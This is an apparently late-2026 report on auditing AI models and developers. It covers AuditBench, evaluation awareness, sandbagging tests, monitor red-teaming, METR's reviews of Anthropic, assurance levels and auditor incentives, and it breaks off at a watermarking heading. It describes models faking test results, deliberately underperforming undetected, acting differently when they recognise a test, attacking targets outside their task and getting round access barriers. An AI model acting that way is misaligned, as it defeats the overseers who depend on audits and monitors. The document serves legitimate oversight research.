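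These figures are also less certain than one would expect from 896 runs, because the agent investigated the same 56 models repeatedly. If the repeats added no information, the 95% interval around 58% would run from about 45% to 70%. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 of the models, some of which appear in the results. A gap of five percentage points between two tools is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but the gap between document-trained and transcript-trained models is far too large to dismiss.

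### Why a working tool may not help the agent

Several tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately but failed to improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent sometimes barely used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often chose opening words the target would probably have used anyway. Scaffolding helped because it did this part of the work for the agent.

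Other tools distracted the auditing agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with no extra tool, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. They identified a model that defers to mistaken users more often than agents using ordinary chat did (41 of 64 runs against 17), but they identified a model that withholds information to protect animals less often (37 of 64 against 60). Honesty steering did more harm because it made targets report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

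In the remaining cases, the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can label, found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Working out a fault from a clue is much harder than seeing that the clue fits a fault already known.

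The tools can still help. On one document-trained model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with a scaffolded tool that needed no access to the activations.

Later work has improved on some of the poor results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a 2026 paper, rebuilt honesty steering with new example pairs and a different way of applying it. The agent's success rate on the document-trained models rose from between 35% and 39% with the original version to between 83% and 91%. This made the worst tool in the benchmark one of the best, at least on the easier half of the models. The experiment did not include the harder, transcript-trained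 half.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one small add-on, the adapter, that makes any of these models describe its own behaviour when asked. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, which they reported as a clear lead over the next-best tool, at 53%. But Sheshadri and colleagues have since found a fault in the training data of their KTO models, retrained the affected ones and rerun their experiments. Their best tool now succeeds in 58.0% of runs, so it is no longer clear that the adapter is ahead.

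### Planted and natural faults

AuditBench measures how well an auditor finds faults that researchers planted. The main doubt about all such tests is whether the auditor would do as well on faults that arise on their own, and there are reasons to think the results could overstate or understate its performance on them.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because narrow training leaves traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training changed a small, readable part of a model's activations, and they warn that a natural fault might be more diffuse. In a small test by Shenoy and colleagues, an adapter made models describe two AuditBench behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviour had entered the model after the adapter's training. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviour had been part of the base model from the start. A fault picked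 up in a company model's original training would resemble the second case.

The adapter also did worse on a fault with many symptoms. In a replica of the model from the 2025 game, it revealed 16 of 52 related bad habits but never the objective behind them.

On the other hand, planted faults may be harder to find than accidental ones, because researchers train the models to hide them. A model whose faults arose by accident has usually had no such training, and might discuss what it is doing in its chain of thought.

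*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about natural faults. The researchers searched for odd behaviour in existing models and tested its causes by editing the prompt and sampling again. In one case, Google's Gemma model was wrong about what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 answers. The cause was the names of two parameters, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

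They then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a tool that reads activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a system that describes activations in ordinary language. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions in this experiment, which used two target models and three families of predictor. The tools' outputs often included both the feature that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but the ordinary-language descriptions explicitly identified one as the cause of the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect.

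This result should lower confidence in such tools' success rates on planted faults, but it does not show that the tools would fail in an audit. The agent was given the behaviour to explain, whereas an auditor has to find it. Most of the behaviours were also ordinary mistakes that nobody had trained the model to conceal.

The outcome of an audit can also depend on how researchers plant the fault. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results depend strongly on the training method, as AuditBench's figures do. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which used medical question-answering models, found that measures of how realistic a model with a planted fault is correlate with the results of later audits. The paper warns that researchers could overfit to those measures too.

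A planted behaviour may be too weak to be a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set two conditions in advance for using 13 of AuditBench's smaller models. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did without that training. Seven of the 13 passed. The main AuditBench results come from larger models, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original did. A similar check on those models would still show how many of the auditor's misses were due to the auditor rather than to weak behaviours.

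### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a company wants to run its payment agent on a new model and thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has some hidden fault of the AuditBench kind. An auditor with a 58% detection rate finds nothing. Out of 100 such models, 20 would have a fault, and the auditor would miss it in 8.4 of them. If it never raised a false alarm, it would also pass the 80 sound models. The chance that a model with a clean audit has a fault is then

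$$\frac{8.4}{8.4 + 80} = 9.5\%$$

The clean audit has roughly halved the company's initial 20% suspicion that the model is faulty. If the auditor also wrongly flagged 30% of sound models, a clean result would be less informative and would lower the suspicion only to 13%. With the 22.2% detection rate for the hardest group of models, and no false alarms, it would fall only to 16%. To lower it to 1%, the auditor would need to detect about 96% of faults.

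Repeating the audit helps only if the auditor's misses are random. Three clean audits with independent misses would reduce the 20% to 1.8%. But the agent's misses in AuditBench were partly systematic, since it found some behaviours in nearly every run and others almost never. If it always missed the same 42% of behaviours, the figure would stay at 9.5% however many times the company repeated the audit. A different tool, or an auditor with different habits, would be a better use of the money than repeating the same audit.

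Even the 58% success rate is generous, because it counts a run as a success if any of ten guesses is right. Somebody with the list of 14 behaviours could pick ten at random, without examining the model, and include the right one 71% of the time. The agent did not have the list, but anyone might guess flattery or excessive deference without it. In a real audit, the company would not know the right answer, so it would have to investigate all ten guesses, and it would match the 58% only if it always recognised the right one.

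The benchmark also includes only models with a planted fault, and the agent always submits ten guesses. There is therefore no false-positive rate, which is why the 30% above is invented, and no test of whether the auditor can correctly report that it found nothing. Including models without planted faults, and letting the agent give no answer, would make the benchmark far more useful to anyone deciding whether to deploy a model.

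### When the model recognises the audit

These calculations assume that a fault is equally visible in an audit and in real use, an assumption that evaluation awareness undermines.

Most measurements count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. OpenAI found such remarks in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's simulated coding tasks and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Apollo Research, in its own, more contrived tests, found them in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a lower reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. The earlier GPT-5.5 had a rate of 27.7% at the lower effort. Apollo had three days for its tests, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

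When OpenAI left out the simulated tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, so stated awareness of being tested does not explain the improvement. This check misses awareness that a model doesn't put into words, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5's evaluation awareness is significant and not always verbalised.

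Counts of remarks can also change because a model's wording changes. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings, measured evaluation awareness was about 30% higher in Claude Mythos Preview than in Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because Mythos Preview phrased its refusals differently.

Researchers can use interpretability to test whether a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. Anthropic identified activations in Opus 4.6 that represent being in an evaluation, suppressed them, and ran its behavioural audits again. The system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. This is better evidence than a count of the model's remarks about being tested because it shows a change in behaviour.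 It suggests that the original audit made Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer than it was, though the suppression may have been incomplete or may have disturbed something else.

Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes attacked targets outside its task. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. However, the institute points out that in some real incidents, other developers' models overstepped their task after wrongly claiming that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

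### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This would matter most in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a low score can lead a developer to release the model with weaker safeguards.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It classified one of the five models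 correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three of the other models as sandbaggers.

The sandbagging models, which deliberately underperformed, were hard to detect because the red team had trained them to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. Probes on the models' activations detected sandbagging better than reading transcripts did, but they also raised false alarms in response to odd habits.

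The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove deliberate underperformance, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. A developer who wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, because removing the underperformance is enough. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training in the short term, but warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that deliberately underperform without having been trained to. The game involved only one blue team and a few models, so its results do not establish a general detection rate.

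Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapter on the two sandbaggers. Of its answers about them, 33.0% included a claim of some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. This improves on the earlier methods, which had found almost no signal, but such a claim only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. The adapter also did not describe what the two models were doing.

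OpenAI told two models, Astra and Sol, to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their chains of thought caught nearly all of the questions Sol deliberately failed, but less than 11% of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures.

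The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which sees the whole record, caught almost none of the wrong answers that either model deliberately gave to the multiple-choice questions, whatever the instructions. A deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." Transformer, a news site, left out "reliably" when it quoted this, which makes the admission sound more absolute.

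These tests show what Astra can do on request. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and only mentioned that its reasoning was being observed, Astra did not hide what it was doing. The UK AI Security Institute also found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. But Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said publicly that he was very worried that Astra was sandbagging on safety-related tasks. The available tests cannot settle whether it was, because detectors miss most sandbagging, and so finding none is only weak evidence that there is none.

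### Audits in recent system cards

Developers now use these methods on the models they release. Anthropic runs an automated behavioural audit in which one model tests another across many scenarios and a judge scores the conversations. It describes Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic also uses the program Petri to compare its models with those of other developers. The UK AI Security Institute ran its simulated cybersecurity challenges for Astra on an internal version of Petri.

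Such scores can rank models on the audit's scenarios, but they don't measure what share of hidden faults the audit would find. AuditBench's 30.9% for Petri doesn't measure that either, because Sheshadri and colleagues used an early version of Petri with its default scenarios, many of which involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and passed the results to a fairly weak agent. A developer could get a more relevant figure by planting faults in copies of the model it intends to release and giving them, along with some untouched copies, to its usual auditors.

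Interpretability methods, once confined to research, are now used in audits too. The system card for Opus 4.6 describes activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs as practical tools for investigation. Attribution graphs trace how parts of a model contribute to an output. Anthropic looked for features linked to deception, reward hacking and distress in Mythos Preview during training (outside summary, *Section 4b*). Internal analyses of Mythos 5 indicated that the model represented some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. An auditor reading only the transcript could have mistaken those actions for carelessness.

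In these cases the tools mostly help to explain behaviour that somebody has already noticed, or to search for concepts that somebody has already named. This is easier than finding an unknown fault, and AuditBench gives more reason to trust the tools for this purpose. The null result from Karvonen and colleagues still applies to explanations of what caused the behaviour.

Checks for sandbagging look weaker. *Sandbagging*, another page of the summary, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts from evaluations of Mythos Preview for signs such as refusals and deliberate mistakes. Reading transcripts failed the blue team in 2025, although the models in that test had been specially trained to defeat this method.

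Critics also doubt that good audit results reflect a real change in the model. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, said he was not encouraged to see several specific kinds of misbehaviour fall from high rates in Sol to almost zero in Astra. He took the drop as a sign that OpenAI had suppressed particular symptoms. In one such test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none.

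OpenAI replies that it built no training environments to target this test, and that it created some of its other tests only after Astra's training had ended. In one of those later tests, the models met a warning or an access barrier during an office task. Sol tried to get round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Suppressing one symptom would not easily explain such a large improvement on a test that did not exist during training, though the improvement is incomplete. OpenAI also says that Astra's lower monitorability makes it more important to develop auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

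Stronger auditors may close some of the gap. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested nine models as auditors on 22 records from ten research projects, some of them sabotaged. The models' general capability correlated strongly with their success at identifying what the saboteur had done, and the correlation stayed between 0.82 and 0.89 when the researchers left out any one model. The exact strength of the correlation is uncertain with so few models and projects, but the result suggests that AuditBench's figures, which come from a small model, may understate what a leading model could find.

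The strongest available auditor may be the audited model itself or a closely related one, which may share its blind spots. Anthropic used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to audit Mythos Preview. Their results showed consistent trends, and Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. This does not rule out shared blind spots, because two models from the same developer could agree and both be wrong.

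## Independent audits of AI developers

Even a perfect audit of a model would miss faults elsewhere in the company that built it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers in August 2026. The company then took a less favourable view of the risk that its models could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. Auditors who only questioned the model would have been unlikely to find the gap, because such classifiers run alongside the model rather than inside it.

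In a developer audit, the auditor checks whether the company's safeguards are running, how well it protects its models from theft, how its staff use models unavailable to the public, whether monitors cover that use, and who has the power to delay a release.

### What auditors examine beyond the model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and harm that emerges from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They checked this list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The list covered every incident that involved a leading general-purpose system and caused very significant harm. It leaves out slow social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

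The abstraction errors they warn of can arise in several ways. An auditor may examine the best-known product while a riskier model runs elsewhere. An audit of OpenAI's products, for example, would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A company may also change the system after the audit by adding a tool or loosening a filter, even if the model stays the same. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out as part of a long chain of tool calls. Finally, a company may protect its public service well but leave its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, easier to steal. A thief could then run the model without any of the company's safeguards.

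To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine evidence about models, computing hardware and governance. Hardware records can reveal an undisclosed training run. Governance includes how staff respond to alerts. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's security tool would have missed the staff's decision in June 2026 to let the ExploitGym run continue.

### Four levels of assurance

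An assurance level indicates how much confidence readers can place in an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditors see and how much they take on trust. At AAL-2 and above, auditors check the company's safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could conclude | What they could miss | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 | Rough cost |
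|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several model versions through an API, chains of thought, some company documents | They found no evidence of a certain dangerous ability | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Now | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to model internals, logs, safety cases, interviews across departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
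| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company is keeping an agreement, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

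At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can catch carelessness but assume the company isn't trying to deceive them. At AAL-3, they would catch most concealment. Brundage and colleagues think that parties with little trust in each other might need AAL-4, for example if the United States and China agreed on safety standards and wanted to verify compliance.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached by December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and they tested a system once rather than continuously. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) likewise found that evaluators of dangerous capabilities often get limited access, information and time. By the standards of some other industries, AAL-1 work would not count as an audit.

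The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are based on the assumption that large investments begin soon, and Brundage and colleagues report "very high uncertainty" about the costs. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems. They know the practical obstacles, but some of their employers would gain from greater demand for audits.

A more basic limitation is that the levels describe access and effort, not accuracy. An AAL-2 team would see more than an AAL-1 team, but nobody has measured how many more faults it would find. The extra access may not help, because in AuditBench several tools that read a model's internals did not improve the auditor's success rate.

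### What METR was shown and what it found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a detailed public record of outsiders checking a developer's claims. In the first review, a pilot, METR (2025) read the full and redacted drafts and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. It judged that the redactions were justified on balance.

Anthropic's next report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe through sabotage, for instance by planting flaws in code or deliberately doing poor safety research. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and a draft of its own internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It had two major objections: Anthropic's evidence of good alignment relied on artificial tests,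 which Opus 4.6 may have recognised as tests, and the main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of employees.

Private information from Anthropic eased some of METR's concerns and added to others. Anthropic told METR that its automated scan for training tasks that rewarded power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had then looked over the unscanned tasks, which made METR less worried. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in one sabotage test's method that had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less concerned about the result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments.

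METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%. At 10% coverage, even a perfect monitor would probably miss most misconduct. Anthropic revised the report after METR's first comments, and METR then withdrew two significant and six minor objections.

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it published a review of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether, with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as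 a probability below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic questioned those five again and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure, but it warned that employees may feel less free in a conversation than in a survey.

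METR (2026) published two versions of its review. The original listed the miscounted answer as a significant issue, and the updated version left it out because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. Someone who read only the updated summary would have learned that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence. Publishing both versions let readers see what the review had changed.

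METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR relied substantially on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use does not yet exist when a company is deciding whether to release a model or let its own staff use it, which is when an audit could do the most good.

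METR has also tested internal monitoring by attacking it. According to METR's *Updates*, a staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported similar results from a three-week test at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. These tests are better evidence than a review of documents because they show what gets past the monitor. They don't give a miss rate, since the testers were looking for weaknesses rather than sampling normal misconduct.

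METR's study of Anthropic had the deepest access of any independent audit so far, but also the heaviest redactions. Over about 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate has a wide interval, from about 1.3 to 3 times, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR said that redactions removed some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk.

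Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This motive is reasonable, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement about some of the most important evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own account of where it stood.

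### Embedded evaluators

A reviewer who receives documents for a few weeks depends on the company to choose the relevant ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

By mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

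METR, the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, has this access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the part of the August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons, the area affected by the classifier gap.

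Even METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Excluding the architecture matters for monitoring because Davies and Bearman want outsiders to use architectural details to check whether a model needs its written reasoning. The exclusion also means the arrangement falls short of AAL-3, although it lasts longer and gives more access to staff than a typical AAL-1 audit.

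OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it was still "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator learns much less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

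The small number of researchers is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs called six people a pilot and said they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but as Krell notes, large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. METR's review of the 16-person survey shows that a few people can find a serious weakness if they know where to look, but not how many they would miss in a company this size.

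### Who pays and who can publish

METR does not accept payment for these assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Donations fund the organisation. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly for its work. Accenture is a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, is also due to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

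METR's control over its publications has grown since early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was an intermediate step. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access and editorial independence for that report than for earlier work. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to a summary in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

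| METR's work | Length | Control over publication | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, March 2026 | 3 weeks | Anthropic could veto it | Five passages of Anthropic's report; METR also reworded one minor point |
| Review on automated research, May 2026 | 7 weeks | Anthropic could veto it | Anthropic cut nothing from the review, but its own report rested on unpublished evidence |
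| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | February–March | Companies cleared non-public evidence only | Evidence that the companies did not clear |
| Study of research speed, November 2026 | 11 weeks | METR drew its own conclusions; Anthropic could redact | Some of the key findings behind the conclusions |
| Embedded team, from October 2026 | Continuing | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Anything in the categories Anthropic may redact |

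Anthropic never used its veto on the two reviews, and METR was free to say that it was conducting them, so a veto would have been noticeable. But even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, so removing it is an improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI still control access because, as CNA notes, they choose who reviews them and can decline to invite a critical reviewer back.

### What there is to audit against

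Auditors in other industries measure a company against a standard. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The agreement does not specify who pays the auditors, what they may see or whom they report to. A company could commission either a year-long investigation of its security or a brief check of its paperwork and say that it had kept the agreement.

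Illinois (SB 315) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405) have approached outside audits through legislation. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law can require a company to accept an auditor it would rather avoid, but the auditor would still need criteria for deciding whether the company passes.

Auditors can use existing rules to check whether a company has addressed a listed risk or followed its own policy, but it is harder to decide whether a safeguard works well enough. Brundage and colleagues compared existing rules with their own list of risks. They found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover only information security. Charnock and colleagues add that the EU code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that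 means.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is the most detailed guidance, but it has the same limitation. It lists many controls for an auditor to check. For protection against malicious inputs, for example, the auditor confirms that the provider has documented its defences, regularly attacks its own models, uses the findings to make improvements, and tracks how well the defences work. An auditor who properly checked this tracking might have noticed an eleven-month gap. But the guideline sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider whose filter missed half of all attacks could pass if it measured the misses and kept trying to reduce them.

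Standards for monitoring are no more developed, so an auditor could confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported their results honestly and still not know whose models were easier to monitor.

### The dispute over private auditors

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wants governments to license private auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. Scholl describes and criticises the plan in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government would decide the safety outcomes it wanted and license organisations to check for them. Developers could choose to take part, and those that were certified would get some protection from lawsuits. An organisation that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

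Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that this would separate technical facts from political choices. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023, in which the private regulator could also impose penalties. Brundage and colleagues give practical reasons for private auditing. Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and AI changes faster than public agencies usually do. Spreading oversight over several bodies also prevents any one from gaining too much power.

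Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, replies that finance has already tried something similar. Before the 2008 crash, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, as Fathom's proposed auditors would, but it didn't help. An agency that turned business away lost money at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. Scholl expects AI auditors to apply the minimum rules and compete on speed and price.

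He also doubts that customers would correct this. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because they would suffer in a fire. But a company buying an AI system may prefer a lenient auditor if stricter rules would remove useful features and other people would bear much of the harm.

Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern. They cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed after accounting fraud, as warnings of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could hardly avoid this because there are so few leading developers. The remedies Brundage and colleagues propose include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a public body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At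 AAL-3, they would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

These measures would reduce the pressure on auditors but not remove it while the developer still chose its auditor. METR's record shows that an outside reviewer can criticise a company that holds a veto. It is weak evidence against Scholl, though, because METR takes no fee and does not compete for clients on price.

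One remedy for the rating agencies' problem was to assign agencies at random. Scholl objects that random assignment would also destroy the competition that Fathom relies on to improve safety testing. A public body could instead assign audits by lottery but give better odds to auditors that had found more faults in past tests. Auditors would then still compete to find faults, but this would work only if somebody measured how many they missed.

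### Measuring the auditors

Two teams could audit the same company without seeing each other's findings. If the first finds *a* faults, the second finds *b*, and *m* faults appear on both lists, the estimated total number of faults is

$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds 12 faults, a second finds 10, and 6 faults appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all faults, which suggests a total of 20. The teams found 16 between them, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. The method assumes that the teams miss faults independently. If both overlook the same kinds of fault, as two similar monitors might, more than four remain.

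Planted faults would give a more direct measure. With a supervising body's agreement, a developer could switch off a monitor in part of a test system or insert a release decision that broke its own rules, then see whether the auditors noticed. An auditor that found all 20 planted faults might still miss up to 14% of such faults, at 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below 5% at the same confidence, it would have to find all of 59 planted faults. A single audit could include only a few, so reliable figures would require many audits.

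Scholl's prediction could be tested with a different comparison, in which several developers each undergo two audits, one by an auditor they choose and one by an auditor assigned at random. If the chosen auditors regularly reported fewer faults in the same companies, that would be strong evidence that developers choose auditors for their leniency. If the two sets of reports were about equally critical, his analogy with the rating agencies would look weaker.

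Davies and Bearman recommend that embedded evaluators or a verification organisation, with deeper access, repeat their comparison of developers. This would be a manageable first trial, because two teams could score the same five indicators and publish how often they disagreed. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed also needs an independent check, which another team with the same access could do without publishing the details Anthropic wants to protect.

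## Watermarking text

Detecting a watermark is easier than auditing a model for faults that nobody has described, because the developer planted the signal and can calculate how often ordinary text will match it by chance. Few other checks on AI have a false-positive rate that can be calculated this way. But the calculation covers only text written without the model, and the hard cases are texts that a person and a model both worked on.

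### Green lists and the z-score

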